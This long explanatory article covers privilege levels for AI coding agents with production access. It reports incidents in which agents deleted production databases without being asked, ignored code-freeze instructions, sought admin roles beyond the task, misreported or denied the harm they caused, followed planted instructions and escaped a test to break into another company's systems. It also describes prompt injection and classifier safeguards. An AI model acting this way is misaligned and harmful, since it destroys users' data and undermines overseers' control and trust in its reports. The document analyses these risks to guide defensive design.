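# Privilege levels for AI coding agents with access to production systems

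## How a coding agent gains power over a live system

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, writing code, running commands and calling other software until it has finished a task. Well-known examples are GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Devin and Codex. They grew out of autocomplete tools, which only suggested the next few words of a program. An agent can now read a whole code repository, plan a change, install the software it needs, test the result and submit it. Some companies also let agents work on production, the live system that real users and data depend on, rather than only on the staging and development copies, where mistakes do little harm.

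*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into six levels, L0 to L5, by what the agent may do without permission and what a person still approves. Up to L2, the software only proposes text, which a person accepts or rejects. At L3, the agent starts to run commands, so an error can affect the developer's machine and the services connected to it. At L4, the person looks only at the result, which may be an application that is already live. The levels describe how a product is used, so the same agent can work at L2 while a developer watches and at L4 overnight.

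The amount of harm an error causes depends on the agent's privileges. A privilege is a right to perform a kind of operation on a resource, and a system other than the model enforces it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer types, "The reports page is slow. Find out why and fix it." The program around the model, known as the host or harness, first assembles a block of text called the context window. This text includes the request, the relevant source files, any instruction files the project keeps for agents (often named AGENTS.md), and descriptions of the available tools. One tool might run shell commands, and another might query a database.

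The host sends this text to the model, and the model outputs more text. That output may include a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. Outputting the call does not run the tool. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

The host runs the commands that the model writes. If the model outputs `DROP TABLE report_cache`, an SQL command that deletes a table and everything in it, the host sends that command over a database connection. To open the connection, the host needs a credential, such as a password or a token (a secret string that a system accepts as proof of the bearer's rights). It may take the credential from a settings file or from the login of the developer who started the host. The model doesn't need to see the credential. Under Anthropic's scheme, the model receives only a tool's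 description and results, not its code, so the host can use a password in that code without the password appearing in the model's text.

When the request reaches the live system, the system checks the credential. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, policies list what each identity may do, and AWS uses them to allow or deny each request. This check does not consider the reason for the request. The system receives the same line of SQL whether the developer wanted the table deleted or the model misjudged which table was spare. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that a system takes as "incontestable proof" of its presenter's authority. A modern token does much the same job, except that anyone who sees it can copy it.

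The host adds the result to the context window, the model outputs its next call, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a case at an unnamed company. (They work for a security vendor and have not released the underlying records, so the case is an illustration and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.) Three developers had switched off their agents' confirmation prompts because the prompts kept interrupting their work. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE` on production. Both targets were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild, and the company lost no data. But no check along the path distinguished a scratch table from a critical one, so the damage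 depended on which table name the model put in the command.

### Two routes to production

Those agents acted directly through a shell, a database connection, or a cloud API (the interface through which programs create, change and delete servers and disks). One authenticated API call deleted the production data of the company PocketOS. The shell gives the broadest access because it can start any program on the machine with the logged-in user's rights. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the harness as a process that acts "under the operator's identity" and inherits that person's access to files, credentials and networks. If a developer's laptop can reach production, the agent usually can too, even if nobody decided to give it that access. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most agents also receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as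 access to the entire file system when one project folder would be enough.

A coding agent can also gain power over a live system indirectly, through the code it writes, and this route is easier to miss. Many software teams release their code through a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipeline, which automatically builds newly accepted code, tests it and installs it on the live servers. The pipeline has its own production credentials, which are powerful because it has to change production. Any code the agent writes may later run with those rights.

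An agent with no production password can still change a live system if it has permission to edit files in a repository. It can write a migration, a script that alters the structure of a database, and the pipeline will run it. It can edit an infrastructure-as-code file, which lists the cloud resources the company wants. If the agent removes the lines describing a database, the tool that applies the file may delete the database to make the cloud match. The agent can also write application code with a bug that erases the wrong customers' records, using the application's own database rights. The pipeline's definition is often a text file in the repository too, and Jha and colleagues point out that an agent that can modify this file can affect the controls that protect the entire development process.

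An agent's power over production depends on more than its credentials. Salomon and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for what an agent can cause given its tools, credentials, network reach and enforced controls. By that measure, an agent without credentials still has power over production if its code goes live unchecked. Reliable controls can also leave an agent with little power even if it has many dangerous tools. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also bases restrictions on consequences. Agents should be able to read code and run tests freely, but triggering a deployment has to pass a gate.

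### Five levels of privilege

Privileges differ in how much damage a mistake can do and whether anyone can undo it. Five levels cover most of the important differences.

| Level | What the holder can do | Database example | Cloud example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | See data, logs or settings without changing them | Run a `SELECT` query on the orders table | Download a file from a storage bucket |
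| Proposal | Draft a change that someone or something else must approve and carry out | Submit a migration for review | Submit an edit to an infrastructure-as-code file for review |
| Reversible write | Make changes that people can undo within a known time at a known cost | Add a row whose identifier the system records | Overwrite a file in a bucket that keeps old versions |
| Destructive | Delete or overwrite data or infrastructure, perhaps for good | Drop a table | Delete the disk that holds a database |
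| Administrative | Change permissions, credentials, logs or backups | Give an account new rights | Rewrite the policy that decides who may use a bucket |

The boundaries between privilege levels are less firm than they look in a table. An agent with read access can't change data but can leak it, and if it reads a file that contains a token, it gains whatever access the token allows. How much proposal access restricts an agent depends on how strictly its changes are reviewed. If the pipeline deploys every change the agent submits, proposal access is write access with a short delay. Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as much as on the command. For example, overwriting a file may be permanent unless the storage bucket keeps old versions.

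Vendors' privilege settings don't match these divisions either. The database PostgreSQL has separate privileges for reading rows (`SELECT`), adding them (`INSERT`), changing them (`UPDATE`) and removing them (`DELETE` and `TRUNCATE`), so an administrator can let an agent add rows without letting it remove any. But an agent that can use `UPDATE` to correct one customer's address can also overwrite every address in the table. PostgreSQL has no separate privilege for dropping a table. That right belongs to the table's owner, normally the account that created it. An agent that connects through that account can therefore drop the table, even if the administrator has granted it few other privileges.

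AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. Write covers creating, modifying and deleting, so creating a storage bucket and deleting one carry the same label. Someone who finds "Write" in an agent's policy therefore cannot tell whether the agent holds a reversible privilege or a destructive one.

Administrative privilege differs in kind from destructive privilege because its holder can remove the safeguards that limit the worst case. If an agent can only drop tables, its owners can list the tables in advance, keep backups elsewhere, log every command and require approval for some of them. An agent with administrative privilege can delete the backups, turn off the log and remove the approval requirement before dropping the tables.

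In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there was any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. To answer this, a reviewer must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the file's access rules, whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on. By the same reasoning, an agent with read-only access to a database that can also edit its own permissions can give itself any access the permission system can grant.

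The most powerful database account is the superuser, which bypasses every permission check except the right to log in, according to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*. An account with the `CREATEROLE` attribute has less power, but it can create other accounts. It does not acquire their privileges by default, but it can gain them by granting itself membership in those accounts. The manual therefore calls the default "a safeguard against accidents, not a security feature". AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes Permissions management, but that category covers only control over access. AWS classifies deleting a backup as Write, even though this also disables a safeguard.

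### Rules in the prompt and limits outside it

This matters mainly because no one can establish beforehand what a model will output. A reviewer can sometimes read an ordinary program's code, find no path that deletes a table, and rule the deletion out. A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, and the software usually picks among the candidates partly at random, so the same request can produce different actions on different runs. Switching off the randomness only partly helps, because even a small change in the surrounding files gives the model a new input, which can lead to a different action. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them which actions are ruled out.

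*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the inputs and the context. It gives the example of a hypothetical model that correctly denies forbidden access 99% of the time. If each decision were independent, the chance that this model would allow at least one of a hundred forbidden requests would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker would succeed more often, because attackers can search for inputs that work.

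Attackers usually supply such inputs through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions. A bug report, a code comment, a web page or a project's README file can all carry this text. The attack works because the context window is one continuous run of text, with no enforced boundary between the developer's instructions and the material the agent works on. Filtering out injected instructions is hard because, as Jha and colleagues note, documentation in a repository legitimately contains instructions, such as the commands for installing the software. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds, since a tool's documentation is useful only if it changes how the agent behaves.

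After a successful prompt injection, the agent uses its own credential to do what the attacker wants. The live system carries out the call because the credential is valid. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

This is why the difference between an advisory rule and an enforced limit matters so much. An advisory rule is an instruction in the model's prompt, such as the line "never run destructive commands on production" in AGENTS.md. The host adds it to the same text as everything else, where it may make a deletion much less likely but cannot make it impossible. An enforced limit is a restriction that code outside the model applies, whatever the model outputs. For example, if the agent's database account neither owns the tables nor can become their owner, `DROP TABLE` returns an error.

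One way to distinguish the two kinds of limit is to imagine replacing the model with a program that outputs random commands. The database account still could not drop the tables, but the line in AGENTS.md would have no effect. Careful training may be valuable, but it would not limit such a program either. A confirmation prompt that the host imposes would still work, but only until somebody switches it off, as the three developers in the scratch-table case did.

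The standard rule for how tight the limits should be is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker and the model means no harm. A second reason was that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this principle, extra rights for a particular action should end as soon as the action does.

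The principle is hard to apply to agents because an agent's job isn't known until a user types it. The developer of a phone app, by contrast, knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once, before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where teams keep code and track problems. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes, and the agent's context now contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written. The researchers list as an open problem how to work out the new permissions from the request without letting that text influence the result.

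## What happened when agents could delete production data

The deletion of PocketOS's production data in April 2026 is among the best documented cases of a coding agent damaging a live system. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, mostly for car rental firms. PocketOS and its cloud host, Railway, have published accounts that differ on the backups and on how far a customer could have limited the token the agent used.

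### PocketOS and Railway

The first account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the day after the incident. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used the model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration.

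The agent hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers, instead of reporting the problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the Railway token it needed for the deletion in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token and the instruction `volumeDelete`. The token was valid, so Railway's API immediately deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production database, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too.

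On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

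Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of Monday 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has everything back. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up their own. The agent's request had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so Crane's first report fairly described what he could see, but the data still existed. PocketOS still needed Railway's staff to get it back, and lost a working weekend in the meantime.

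The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, still gives the early, uncorrected account. It describes the loss of the database and all backups but omits the recovery.

The disagreement about tokens matters more for deciding an agent's privileges. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", referring to the account that can do anything on a computer. He said Railway's customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything the customer owns, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it. OAuth lets an outside app act for a user with permissions the user has granted. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of the four.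 Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

So Crane was wrong that Railway offered nothing narrower, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. The workspace and project tokens restrict where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab does not describe any restriction on what the holder can do there. A staging token would have failed against a production volume. But a token for the production project, a natural choice for managing a live site's domains, might still have been able to delete the volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and in Abdelwahab's list only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps, comes close.

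The request also bypassed one of Railway's safeguards. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments, but he does not say whether the editor's approval prompts were switched on. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

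### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The job was a minor bug fix, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese article on agent accidents. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times spoke to four people familiar with the matter for its report on the incident, which The Decoder summarises in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

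The Financial Times also reported that this was possible because AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but these engineers did not need that approval.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the newspaper's report. It blamed the outage on user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and said that AI was not the cause. The company had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that the outage affected one service in one region and that it received no customer inquiries about it. The company told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It is unclear from this whether someone had changed the setting or had approved the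 deletion.

The newspaper's sources described what Kiro did, while Amazon described the permissions that allowed it, so the accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. The deletion required both Kiro's plan and the misconfigured role. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. But it responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it regarded the missing second approval as part of the fault.

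Accounts of a second event conflict more sharply. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a separate outage. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the problem was confined to an internal system, but neither describes what happened. The public evidence for this event is much weaker than for the December outage.

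People sometimes confuse these incidents with a separate set of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon says only one of those outages involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the change, so this was not a case of an agent misusing its access.

### Live data treated as disposable

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts applications. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. @IT reports that he told the agent eleven times not to make changes. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month.

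Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, it did not have to find a stray token. The freeze was only advisory, because it instructed the model but left the connection to the database open. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically.

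Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether a shared database could explain the loss. They built an offline copy of the situation, in which a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze. The project's automated tests recreated a table in the production database, so an agent that ran them to check its repair erased the production records. In an otherwise identical control version, the tests used a temporary database. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

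This is good evidence that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, even when the agent is only testing its own work. It doesn't prove that Replit's agent ran a test suite, because the researchers had to reconstruct details that the public reports left out. The result also varied by product. Neither Codex nor Claude Code deleted the records when Wang and colleagues ran the scenario three times in each.

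In early 2026, Claude Code deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, by running `terraform destroy`. Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool, lists the cloud resources it manages in a state file, and this command deletes everything on the list. If the state file is out of date, the list may not match what the developer expects. Wang and colleagues describe the case as a deletion with an old state file and classify it as an action on the wrong target. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, titled his account "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS".

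*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian-language report (Antipov, 2026), retells a developer's Reddit post about a July 2026 incident involving a command that sounds harmless. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems without supervision.

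The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's migration files. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied the live database.

All 22 tables were affected. The migration files were also out of date, so when Prisma rebuilt the structure it left out two tables, one for blog posts and one for API keys. The developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources. A reviewer who looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have approved this command, because the address after it was what made it dangerous.

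### Reports from autumn 2026

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. The backup system had failed, and the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edit. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". Wang and colleagues count the story among the records that a more detailed source contradicts.

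Other reports from these months concern files on personal computers. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), in Spanish, describes a developer who gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on tools for analysing stock-option prices. The agent completed ten. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk. When the agent emptied the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions to the developer's real work and removed 48,218 files there in 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which held the earlier versions, and commenters on the developer's post criticised the lack of a remote copy.

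William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He was luckier and got them back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Neither case involved a hosted service, but the stock-options deletion resembles the Prisma one because in both, the computer applied an operation meant for a disposable copy to the original.

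### Shared causes

| Cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test or development work could reach live data | PocketOS, SaaStr, Prisma, stock options | A staging task ended in the deletion of a production volume |
| The action hit the wrong target | DataTalks.Club, Prisma, stock options | Prisma emptied the live database as if it were a scratch one |
| The agent had more access than its task needed | PocketOS, Cost Explorer, Prisma | A token made for changing web addresses could delete a database |
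| Nobody else had to approve the action | PocketOS, Cost Explorer, Prisma | Engineers could let Kiro make changes without a second person's approval |
| An instruction to the model was the main prohibition | PocketOS, SaaStr | A code freeze left the database connection open |
| The deletion also damaged the means of recovery | PocketOS, stock options | The deletion damaged the Git history along with the files |

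Most of the cases appear in more than one row, so arguments over who was to blame rarely settle anything. At PocketOS, the model made a bad decision and the token was too powerful. Fixing either problem would probably have saved the database.

The wider record looks similar. Wang and colleagues identified 72 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent of some kind caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. The researchers assigned each incident the one cause closest to the agent's decision. They attributed 23 to the agent acting on the wrong target, 21 to it taking a major step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have imposed, and only 7 to it breaking an explicit instruction. Sixty-two incidents involved no attacker.

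Their experiments also bear on a reply Crane expected, that he should have used a better model. Across 108 reconstructions and five current models, differences between the scenarios accounted for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the models for 2%. The researchers also examined 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, a tool's output had revealed the danger before the agent acted. The agent's text did not identify the danger beforehand in any of the 164.

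### Confessions and other weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent listed the principles it had violated, and he presented this as an admission "on the record, in writing". But a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, from what is in its context window, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question about it. The explanation may be correct, but it is not a log of what led to the command.

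In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands". But it had deleted the volume by sending a web request to Railway, not by using Git, the program that stores a project's versions. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, yet the agent confessed to breaking it. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible given the task, but checking it would require seeing which commands the agent ran beforehand and what they returned.

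Agents can also misreport the damage they cause. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final messages with the state of the files and databases. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that he could not roll back a database, which he then recovered.

The human accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane wrote during a crisis, was angry with two suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. Railway wants customers to trust it with agents, and Amazon sells Kiro. The Prisma and stock-options stories each rest on one person's Reddit post. When Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find, they confirmed 168 as written and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted 2 others, and 7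 remained unconfirmed.

Rebuilding an incident can test a claimed cause only if the original report gives enough detail. The researchers' simulations did not reproduce the cloud versions of the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions. The reports included the harmful command but few details of the conversation and tool results before it, so the researchers had to guess at them. They acknowledge that a failed reconstruction doesn't show that a report is false.

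### Why the cases give no rate

These sources give neither the number of harmful sessions nor the number of sessions in which an agent had production access, so they cannot be used to calculate how often agents damage production. The rate depends heavily on the second number. If the 62 incidents without an attacker had all come from sessions with production access, the rate would be about one in 160 with 10,000 such sessions, but about one in 160,000 with ten million.

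Published incident counts cannot fill the gap, and they measure different things. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security and benefits if the problem looks large. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, including attacks that researchers demonstrated without harming any customer. Any such collection probably overrepresents incidents that people find worth writing about, as Wang and colleagues say of their own.

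In the larger set of 199 incidents, which includes demonstrations and vendors' own evaluations, cases without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. This could be because agents became more dangerous, more people used them, or more journalists covered them.

Wang and colleagues tested five models in scenarios built around a known hazard. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Because the researchers built the hazard into the scenarios, these figures do not measure how often an agent meets such a hazard at work.

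The other set comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automated classifier reviewed them. The share of all sessions could be far lower, since these had already been flagged. The comparison between the two groups is also uncertain because they may differ in their users and the work they were doing.

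Public counts also miss most of the accidents that somebody stopped in time. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to take a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier blocked Claude both times, and the public knows about these incidents only because Anthropic used them to promote the feature that caught them.

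## Should a model hold destructive privileges at all?

In one of the internal sessions Anthropic described, Claude had enough access to queue deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs, and only a classifier stopped it. People who have dealt with such accidents disagree about whether a model should have that much access. Crane and many security researchers want something other than the model to make the final decision on any deletion. Amazon treats the problem as ordinary access control, in which it matters little whether a person or a program holds the rights. Others would give models more privileges as tests show they are more reliable, because withholding privileges also has drawbacks.

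### The case for never granting them

After PocketOS lost its database, Crane argued that a vendor's instructions to its model "cannot be the only safety layer". He wants the limits built into the API, the tokens and the code that handles deletions. Before any destructive operation, he would also require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so only approval by message would meet his standard, and only if the agent could not read the messages. Under these rules an agent would have only proposal access for deletions.

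Christodorescu and colleagues give a more theoretical reason. Security engineers try to rest a system's safety on a few components that always behave the same way, such as the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops the processor from running code in memory marked as data. The researchers ask readers to imagine building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only some of the time. A model that decides which deletions are safe is similarly unreliable, and the researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component. They don't call for a ban on destructive privileges, but if they are right, a model's own judgement should never be the only safeguard against an irreversible deletion.

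This argument is stronger for irreversible actions than for most software errors. A company that releases a bug can usually notice it, fix it and do better next time, but a company that loses its only copy of its customers' records may not survive. Alexey Grigorev, whose agent destroyed the DataTalks.Club systems, recovered his data with help from AWS support, but he still wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. By letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

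### The case that this is ordinary access control

After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon argued that a misconfigured role is dangerous no matter what tool, if any, is used. This argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. If Amazon had banned Kiro and left the role alone, the next careless person or faulty script could have caused the same outage. Companies have always had to give powerful rights to people who are probably but not certainly reliable, and they have developed narrow roles and peer review to manage the risk. On this view, a model may hold a destructive privilege wherever a person in the same job could safely hold it, with the same precautions.

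Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects mainly to how Amazon uses this argument, crediting AI when things go well and blaming its engineers when they don't. He writes a newsletter about AWS and doesn't think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous. He also points out that peer review needs reviewers, and Amazon has laid off thousands of employees while pressing the rest to use AI tools.

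Amazon's account of its record is also in dispute. Nolan reports that internal documents about outages on Amazon's shopping site originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a staff meeting to discuss them. Amazon denies that AI caused any of them.

The main gap in Amazon's argument is that it doesn't address how often harm can happen. A misconfigured role is dangerous whoever holds it, but the danger is greater with an agent that performs hundreds of operations a day, or one that is more likely than an engineer to delete an environment to fix a minor bug.

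### The case for letting privileges follow reliability

Suppose old log files fill a server's disk at three in the morning and a payment service stops. The engineer on call might need twenty minutes to wake up, log in and find the cause. An agent with the right to delete old logs might restore the service in one minute, while an agent with read-only access could only describe the problem and wait. Someone who takes this delay seriously would measure how often a model makes destructive errors and extend its privileges as that rate falls.

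OpenAI follows a similar rule internally. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its most capable released model, staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed a set of alignment tests (which measure how far a model acts as people intend) and a period of restricted use. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against unwanted actions and treats monitoring as an extra layer. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI adds that it turned failures seen in real use into tests, and that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely in production. If that holds generally, test results are a reasonable basis for granting privileges.

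OpenAI also acknowledges that restrictions have drawbacks, warning in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work. But it has not concluded that customers should give agents destructive privileges. When it released the previous generation in July, it advised users to supervise the agent's work, particularly in long sessions.

The evidence for the benefit is the weakest part of this case. A developer can test how often its model makes mistakes, but the value of a faster repair depends on the service, and the payment example above is invented. To settle the question, companies that let agents repair outages would need to publish how many minutes the agents save and how often the agents make an outage worse.

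### How small error rates add up

Let p be the chance that a single action is a destructive error, and n the number of actions the agent takes while it holds the privilege. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 10,000, this is about 63%. An agent that takes 40 actions a day would reach 10,000 in about eight months. To keep the chance to 1% over the same number of actions, p would have to be about one in a million.

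The expected loss from an agent's errors is n × p × L, where n is the number of actions, p is the chance of an error on each action, and L is the cost of one error. Over 10,000 actions, an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error makes one error on average, so if L is $500,000, the expected loss is also $500,000. Training that made the model ten times more reliable would reduce this to $50,000. The company could instead connect the agent through an account that can delete only scratch tables, each of which costs $500 to rebuild. The expected loss would then be $500, even with the original model.

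Training lowers p, while privilege limits cap L. The cap has an advantage that the formula doesn't show, because a company can work out L by listing what a credential can delete but can only estimate p from the model's behavior. Even if that estimate is far too low, the agent in the example can delete only scratch tables.

An average can also hide the risk of a loss that the company can't survive. A company with thousands of systems can absorb an occasional loss and judge its agents by their average cost, but a $500,000 loss would ruin one with a single database and $200,000 in the bank, even if the average were low. This may partly explain why Crane and Amazon draw such different conclusions from similar events.

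By the same arithmetic, if each use of a privilege brings a benefit B, the privilege is worth granting on average when B is greater than p × L, or when p is less than B/L. Suppose restoring the payment service nineteen minutes sooner is worth $1,000. If the agent's account could also delete a database worth $5 million, the agent would have to make fewer than one such error in 5,000 uses. If the account could delete only old logs worth $100, its deletions could cost at most $100, so the company would hardly need to measure p.

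### Why errors may come together

The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent. Copies of the same model break this assumption because they share the same weights, and so the same faults. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every action carries a tiny risk, or that the model nearly always fails in one situation out of 10,000. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the choice of scenario mattered far more than the choice of model, which suggests that the second description is often more accurate.

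Suppose a hundred copies of a model each manage a database, and a cloud provider changes the wording of an error message in a way that every copy misreads as a reason to rebuild its database. If the copies' errors were independent, the company would probably lose one database, notice, and stop the other agents, but a shared fault could destroy all hundred within the hour. Shared faults don't change the expected loss, which is the sum of the expected losses for each database whether or not the errors are related. But they make a year without accidents more likely and the eventual accident much larger, so a long clean record is less reassuring than if the errors were independent.

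Agents can also influence each other. In one test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model before Astra, engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, followed them in 11%. OpenAI's work on this problem draws on an incident earlier in the year, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

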